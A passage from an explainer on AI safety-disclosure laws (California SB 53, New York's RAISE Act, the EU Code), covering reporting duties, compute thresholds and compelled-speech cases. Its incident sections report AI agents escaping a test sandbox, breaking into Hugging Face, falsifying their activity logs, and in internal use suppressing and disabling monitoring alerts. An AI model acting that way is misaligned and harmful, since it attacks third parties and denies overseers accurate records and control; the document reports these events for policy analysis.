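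| What goes to the authority | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, both confidential | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Technical documents on request and incident reports; under the Code, the full safety framework and a report on each model |
| Which authority | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
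| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

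The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, is stricter than California's SB 53 in several places. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts as soon as a company has good reason to believe that one has happened. In California, a large developer can replace its quarterly summary of internal risks with any "reasonable schedule" it chooses, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the schedule. The New York regulator can also add reporting requirements by rule, and large developers pay its running costs. But SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and the RAISE Act has no such section.

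Only the European fine rises with a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, and 3% of that is $138 million. A fine based on its 2026 revenue could exceed $1 billion. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### What kinds of claim do the laws ask for?

| What the company reports | Kind of claim | What could show that it is wrong |
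|---|---|---|
| A safety incident | Record | The developer's logs, or the victim's |
| How far outside evaluators took part | Record | The evaluators' own account |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Measurement | A second run of the test, or a better one |
| The risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe | Forecast, based partly on measurements | Nothing yet, though outsiders can examine the reasoning |
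| When the company's models will reach the next level of risk (EU Code only) | Forecast | The passage of time |

An incident report under SB 53 includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An investigator with access to the developer's logs could check nearly all of this. California and New York exempt these reports from their freedom-of-information laws, so the public cannot check them. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York's regulator must do so from 2028.

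Test results reach the public sooner, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or how thorough they must be. A developer that makes one quick attempt to get a model to do something dangerous can comply as fully as one that spends a month trying, unless its own framework promises more. Signatories of the EU Code agree to try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it would.

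The risk assessments depend on forecasts. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control.

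Nobody can look up the probability of such an event, so the laws require the company to show how it reached its judgement. Its framework must cover ten subjects, including the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards the company then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Suppose a framework defines a model as dangerous if it can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, and describes the test for this. A biologist can then argue that the test is too easy or the threshold too high, even if nobody knows whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

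The EU Code requires more detailed reasoning. A signatory must justify releasing each model and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far, and regulators can later score that estimate for accuracy. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

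SB 53 makes a large developer write its own framework and comply with it, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. OpenAI has already faced two accusations that would have been harder to make if it had promised less. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a model in its "high risk" category for cybersecurity without the safeguards its framework called for, Fortune (2026) reported. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring a description "in detail", a phrase California's law leaves out.

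Companies may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Both state laws require them to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

### When is a statement about catastrophic risk unlawful?

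SB 53 bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as official documents, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

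An exception covers statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". It is closer to the SEC's Rule 175 than to the safe harbour for company forecasts, which can protect a sincere prediction that had no reasonable basis.

Here is how the test might apply to three invented statements:

- **"We ran all our biological tests before release."** This is a record. If the company skipped half of the tests, the statement is false. An executive who relied on a careful but mistaken report from staff might still have a defence.
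- **"Our tests show that the model cannot help anyone make a pathogen."** This is a measurement. It could mislead if the company made one weak attempt, because a reader would assume a serious effort.
- **"We think the risk of a catastrophe from this model is very low."** This is a forecast, and a later catastrophe would not by itself make it unlawful. Internal messages putting the risk at 10% would be strong evidence that the company had not made it in good faith.

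SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, but SB 53 protects the public, so courts will have to decide whose judgement counts. A customer might ignore a small change in risk that an emergency planner would want to know about.

Every frontier developer must obey the ban, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones. A company with revenue of $400 million could therefore break the ban without facing a fine under SB 53. The Attorney General might still be able to sue it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

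### Which models do the thresholds cover?

In the article where he answered OpenAI's proposal on pretraining loss, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many of them used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. SB 53 counts those stages too, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall below its threshold.

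Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because a company qualifies by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, finds the disclosure consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to models above the threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | Which frontier developers | Does it cover a model below 10^26? |
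|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones | No |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large ones | No |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large ones | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | No, though the law encourages it |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All | Only if the statement also concerns how the company manages risk from its frontier models |
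| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All | Yes |

Suppose a company trains model A with 3 × 10^26 operations and later uses better methods to train a more capable model, B, with 6 × 10^25. The company must publish a report on A when it releases it, but it can release B without one. If the company then lost control of B and B hurt someone, SB 53 would not require it to file an incident report. Anthropic publishes long safety reports with its models anyway, so for now the gap affects its legal obligations more than its actual reporting.

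The whistleblower rules cover more models because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model of any size. A safety researcher at that company would be fully protected if they warned the Attorney General about B, even though the company has no duty to report on B.

Developers have to add up compute from all stages of training. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. SB 53 doesn't mention the compute that a larger model uses to write training material for a smaller one, but the introductory recitals of the EU's AI Act do count it.

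The EU threshold is also one-tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations falls outside both state laws, but the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is dangerous enough.

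Legislators chose training compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. If 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips each run at 40% of their top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 96 days. An auditor could check the total from the log of computing jobs. People outside the company have to estimate it, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company that publishes nothing has broken the law.

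A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI has projected that a growing number of models will pass any given level of compute, so regulators must either raise the level or cope with many more models. As chips get cheaper, more unremarkable models will pass 10^26 operations. At the same time, better training methods let some of the best models stay below it. To address this, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

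The revenue threshold exempts small companies from most duties. It includes affiliates, so xAI has to count the revenue of its owner, SpaceX. The threshold is based on the previous year's revenue, so it can miss companies that grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, so if SB 53 had been in force in 2025, the company would have counted as small throughout a year in which it took in $4.6 billion. A laboratory with $10 billion from investors would also count as small for as long as it had no sales.

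### Who learned about the Hugging Face incident, and when?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said five customer datasets had been accessed.

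| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Duty under an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public that someone had hacked it | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public that its own models were responsible | None |
| 10 August | State legislators learned at a hearing that SB 53 had not required a report | None |
| Late August | OpenAI published its report, and outside investigators published theirs | None |
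| 30 September | California's Attorney General demanded information by subpoena | None; the state used its general investigative powers |
| 16 November | The public learned from a lawsuit that there had allegedly been many more incidents | None |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. During those days, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack.

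SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

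Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories don't apply. Late amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Jonathan Snow, a senior official of the emergency office, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

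Whether the fourth category applies is less clear than that answer suggests. KQED describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but the fourth category requires none of these. Investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply.

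The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The state can say that trying to steal the answers to a test is far less serious than causing $1 billion of damage. Critics can answer that agents willing to hide their actions and attack another company for test answers might do much more harm if they had more to gain. Reasonable people could disagree, and the law lets the developer decide first. A company that decides an incident doesn't qualify files nothing, so the state can't review that decision unless it learns of the incident some other way.

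New York's law would have made no difference had it been in force, because it uses the same four categories and its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that fall within them.

The EU Code is broader on this point because it makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable even if nobody is hurt, with an initial report due within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The exemption fits the unreleased model much better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

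Mission Local reports that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. That left people with the power to demand answers to find out what OpenAI knew in May and what it did about it.

### California's lawsuit and the Commission's plans

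Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress also asked for records, with little success. California went furthest when its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than seven weeks after serving a subpoena.

According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a company's voluntary disclosures can leave out most of the incidents it acknowledges to investigators. The count alone doesn't show how dangerous the undisclosed incidents were, because "loss of control" can cover anything from a serious break-in to an agent opening the wrong file.

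The state based its case on older and more general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations, and SB 53 provides for neither.

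Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking the companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing outside the Commission's authority.

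An investigation would test that exemption and show how the Commission uses its new powers. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, after the July break-in. It can now require a provider to hand over documents and give access to a model for evaluation, and it can fine a company for supplying misleading information.

### What does the US federal government require?

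No federal AI law requires developers to report on their models' safety, although a presidential order once did. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered these reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and their safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that SB 53 later adopted. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

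An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Access can be more useful than a written report because officials can run their own tests instead of trusting the company's. But the public learns nothing directly from this access, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works.

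It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. A company that knows the government can block its product has a strong reason to hand over whatever officials ask for, even if no law specifies what they may ask for.

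The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 a Republican-backed budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, opened an inquiry that suggested it might use its own powers to override state laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

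On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he told the FCC's chairman to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency with authority over the subject, or a court ruling, such as one finding that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech.

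California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state's emergency office can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's. New York's law has a similar clause but still requires copies of the reports. If Congress passed a strict enough law, companies could therefore avoid reporting the same incident under three sets of rules. The states would lose much more if Congress overrode their laws without creating a federal reporting duty.

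### Does disclosure make a model safer?

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) acknowledges that the bill sets no safety standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage risk. A developer could therefore publish an honest assessment that its new model is dangerous, release the model the same day, and still comply with SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release. Critics object that developers can explain a risk without reducing it.

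They also doubt that the explanations are reliable. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Late amendments then weakened SB 53. A California Legislature analysis shows that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal risks confidential. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

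The main reply is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It argues that governments may lock in bad policy if they make rules too early, but leave people unprotected if they wait too long. Disclosure, it argues, produces the evidence needed to write better rules, and in the meantime leaves the design of safeguards to the companies, which have most of the expertise. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and agrees that California needs stronger ways to verify companies' claims and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

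The lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports this reply. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own publications, including a report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These publications helped the state seek changes in how the company works. The incident also changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

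The same case shows why voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a legal duty. When KQED covered the hack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes. Other companies may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. OpenAI's disclosure gave the state material for a lawsuit, so a competitor could easily conclude that not disclosing is safer. A duty that covers every developer removes most of that advantage, provided that it defines incidents broadly enough to include the important ones and someone can check whether a company has left any out.

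## What limits a government's power to compel disclosure?

In the United States, a court can strike down a reporting law because it compels companies to speak. The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. It does little to protect fraud, so a state can punish a developer for lying to its customers. A reporting duty can be harder to defend, because a company may object to it even if the report would be entirely true.

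The First Amendment doesn't bind the EU, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Governments everywhere also have to consider trade secrets and the risk that a disclosure could help attackers.

### Three tests for compelled speech

| Test | When US courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what a company sells | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
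| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is not much broader than it needs to be |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The interest is compelling, and no less restrictive method would serve it |

Governments usually win under *Zauderer* and usually lose under strict scrutiny, so the two sides argue mostly about which test applies.

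In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline because an advertiser has very little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about the terms of his own service.

The Supreme Court applied this test narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics run by opponents of abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that the notice was probably unconstitutional because it described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to post a notice that they were unlicensed. Although this was a plain fact, the requirement still failed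 because California had not shown that it addressed a real problem, and the required wording could drown out a centre's own advertisement. The Court added that it was not questioning long-standing health and safety warnings or required disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products.

### Conflict minerals and content moderation

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies then had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this requirement in *NAM v. SEC* in 2014 and confirmed its decision in 2015. The majority thought the phrase made companies confess to moral responsibility for a war. The dissenting judge argued that the law defined the phrase precisely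 and that companies could add their own explanation. Companies still had to investigate and file a report.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to send the state reports twice a year. According to Libertarian Guide's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, the reports had to include whether and how a company defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, applied strict scrutiny and held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional.

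A count of posts flagged as disinformation is a record, but a company that reports it also has to take a position on a political question, because people disagree about whether a given post is disinformation or an unpopular opinion. AI laws could have the same problem if they make companies sort events into contested categories.

### Emissions figures and climate-risk reports

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. By the court's estimate, roughly 1,971 companies must report their emissions and 2,675 must report their climate risks, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth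 Circuit* (2026).

| What companies must report | Test the court applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy (Scopes 1 and 2) | Intermediate scrutiny | Duty stays in force |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3) | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Climate-related financial risk | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that both laws compelled "ideological" and "judgment-laden" speech (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The court largely agreed about the risk reports but not about reports of a company's own emissions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may be a sign of lower returns. The judges also credited studies in which such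 mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. They didn't decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied, because the emissions reporting requirement probably passed the stricter test.

By contrast, a risk report requires a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to say how climate change should affect its strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw these as subjective judgements on a politically contested subject. The court thought California could have used milder methods, such as rewarding companies that report voluntarily.

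This line is close to the one between records and forecasts, but Scope 3 emissions complicate it. They are not forecasts, because they have already happened, but other companies produce them and the reporting company often has to estimate them from industry averages. The court thought such figures too inaccurate, and too remote from investors' decisions, to justify forcing a company to publish them.

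The ruling determines only which duties California can enforce while the lawsuit continues. The trial court must now decide whether the duty to report a company's own emissions can stand without the Scope 3 duty. If it can't, all of SB 253 could fall. Mark Bennett, one of the three judges, had also joined the *X Corp.* decision and would already have blocked both laws, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026).

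### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the size of the datasets, their sources or owners, when the developer collected them, whether it paid for them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). AB 2013 has no minimum company size, so it applies to many developers that SB 53 does not cover.

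xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argues that the law is too vague. In early March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

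The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty remains in force.

xAI's best argument is that California isn't correcting any deception. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports the company's view that the state offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which can't justify compelling speech. If curiosity were enough, a state could make companies disclose almost anything. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

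California replies that the summaries help people compare products and judge where a product's biases might come from. In a brief supporting the law, quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers warns that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data. Customers who choose a model for its score have an interest in knowing this.

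California probably has the stronger case on free speech. The climate ruling, which came nine days before the hearing, upheld a duty to report facts about a company's own operations, and most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires are similar facts about a company's product. The state's main weakness is a lack of evidence. It could cite studies of emissions reporting, but AB 2013 is too new for anyone to have measured its benefits.

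A ruling for xAI could affect many other laws, depending on the court's reasoning. The company wants the courts to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research group, says this would call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many financial disclosure rules. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar worries among other legal experts. A ruling that AB 2013's wording is too vague would do much less damage, because the legislature could rewrite the law.

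### Four duties under these tests

Suppose a state required large AI developers to publish their quarterly revenue, their safety incidents, their model's score on a named test, and their estimate of the chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe.

The duty to disclose revenue is the safest from legal challenge, because revenue is a fact about the company's own business and US courts have long accepted that governments can regulate the information investors receive. The climate ruling also rejected the argument that California should have limited emissions reports to public companies. That weakens an objection a private developer could raise, that the public has no investment decision to make because the company isn't selling it shares.

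A state could argue that AI incidents are records, like the accidents that airlines have to report. The developer's best reply is to object to the wording. "The model deceived its developer" attributes an intention to software, and experts disagree about whether that makes sense. A company could argue, as X did, that the law forces it to take the state's side in the debate. The requirement would be easier to defend if the state asked companies to report specific events, such as "an agent deleted 40 log entries and then reported that the log was complete".

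A test score can be as factual as a car's fuel economy if the law specifies the test. But a developer who believes the test is misleading could cite a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision. The court blocked a California warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was known to cause cancer, because most regulators disagreed. A state could answer that the warning stated a conclusion, while a score only reports a test result. "The model answered 62% of these biology questions correctly" is therefore much easier to defend than "this model is a biological hazard", especially if the company can print its criticism of the test next to the score.

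A law requiring developers to publish an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would probably fail under current Ninth Circuit law. WilmerHale quotes the court objecting that SB 261 made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question", and a developer could raise the same objection to this requirement. If the developer believes that no meaningful number exists, the law would also force it to state an opinion it doesn't hold.

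The state still has a serious argument. The estimate would concern the company's own product, not the world's climate policy, and the US nuclear regulator already requires designers of new reactors to analyse the probability of severe accidents. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest even under strict scrutiny. California could also cite its allegation that OpenAI left most of its incidents undisclosed as evidence that voluntary reporting doesn't work. But it would have to show that publishing the estimates makes a catastrophe less likely, which nobody has yet done.

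A state could instead require a company to publish any estimate it has already made. A statement such as "Our risk team put the chance at 2% in March" is a record of a past estimate, although a court might still see it as a compelled opinion. The bigger drawback is that the easiest way to comply would be to stop making estimates.

### Would "super intelligence" be a lawful label?

On 28 November 2026, President Trump complained in a post that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence". He wrote that SEC chairman Paul Atkins "will soon be making that term mandatory", as quoted in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name* (Tangermann, 2026). The SEC had issued no such rule by the next day, according to *Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'* (Faisal, 2026). The post didn't specify who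 would have to use the term, but the SEC has little or no power over Fox News broadcasts, as *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (Inquisitr, 2026) points out.

An executive order of 29 September already directs federal agencies to use the new term. It doesn't apply to private companies and has no penalties, according to *特朗普称SEC将强制企业使用SI，此前他曾炮轰AI不准确* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The report says the SEC could define the term and treat similar ones as misleading, or issue guidance and ask companies that don't follow it to explain why. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including an estimate of its costs and benefits.

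The label is a hard case because it looks like a simple choice of words. Regulators often standardise vocabulary. US rules define "organic" on food and "proved reserves" in oil companies' filings, and common terms help investors compare companies. If an SEC rule defined "super intelligence" as whatever companies used to call AI, a company that used the term would not be saying anything false under that definition.

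But Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) notes that the term already describes hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If a retailer with a customer-service chatbot wrote in its annual report that it "uses super intelligence", some investors would think the company had something far more powerful. The SEC would then be requiring the kind of exaggeration that it has punished investment advisers for.

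*NAM v. SEC* is the closest precedent, since it involved the same agency and a phrase the government had defined. The majority rejected the idea that an official definition makes a label factual, because the government could then force companies to use any slogan by defining it. 财联社 describes the renaming as one of Trump's attempts to improve AI's poor public image, a motive that would make it harder for the SEC to argue that it was only trying to inform investors.

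A court can block a required label even when a laboratory test can verify the facts behind it. A federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico from requiring a label on products intentionally made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*. No test can settle whether a chatbot is a "super intelligence", so a label that depends on that question has a much weaker factual basis.

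A court would therefore probably strike down a binding rule. Guidance might be more effective because it is harder to challenge. A company waiting for SEC staff to approve its share offering also has good reason not to argue about a word.

### Trade secrets

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A government that publishes a trade secret may owe the owner compensation, because the Constitution forbids taking private property for public use without paying for it.

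In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated Monsanto's pesticide test data as property. The government could publish data that Monsanto had submitted knowing it might be disclosed, but had to compensate the company if it published data it had promised to keep secret. In 2002, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

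xAI's claim resembles the tobacco companies', but AB 2013 asks for much less than a recipe. OpenAI's summary names only broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users, and synthetic data. California says that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial account could tell rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source. If a developer's model were unusually good at chemistry and its summary named a little-known laboratory archive, competitors would try to license the same archive within days.

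A trade-secret claim is weaker for information the company must publish elsewhere. Under the EU's template for training-data summaries, large developers list the websites that supplied the most scraped text. Once a company has disclosed a source there, it can no longer claim that source as a secret in California.

Secrecy also hurts the people the law is meant to help. Popular AI points out that an illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset to check, but AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A vaguer summary protects trade secrets better, but the illustrator learns less from it.

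### Security-sensitive findings and redaction

Some test results are dangerous to publish. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing the prompt would help people who want to make one, at least until the developer fixes the model. Software security flaws pose a similar problem, so researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days.

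That approach works less well for AI because some flaws can't be fixed. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but if it has released the weights for download, people can keep using the copies they have. The method used to find a flaw may also work on competitors' models. Even so, a developer can usually publish the result without the method. For example, it could report that the model gave usable help in 3 of 200 attempts and that a new filter then blocked all three.

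SB 53 lets the developer make the first decision about what to redact, which creates a risk that it will remove embarrassing results by calling them security matters. When people sue a US government agency for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency normally has to list what it withheld and justify each item, and a judge can read the originals in private. SEC staff can likewise ask for the full version of a contract that a company has redacted. In both cases, someone with no stake in keeping the information secret can compare the redacted and full versions.

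Readers also need to know whether the redactions affect a report's conclusion. METR negotiated the right to tell them this about its assessment of Anthropic, but a company that redacts its own report may have no reason to tell them.

### What confidential reporting solves

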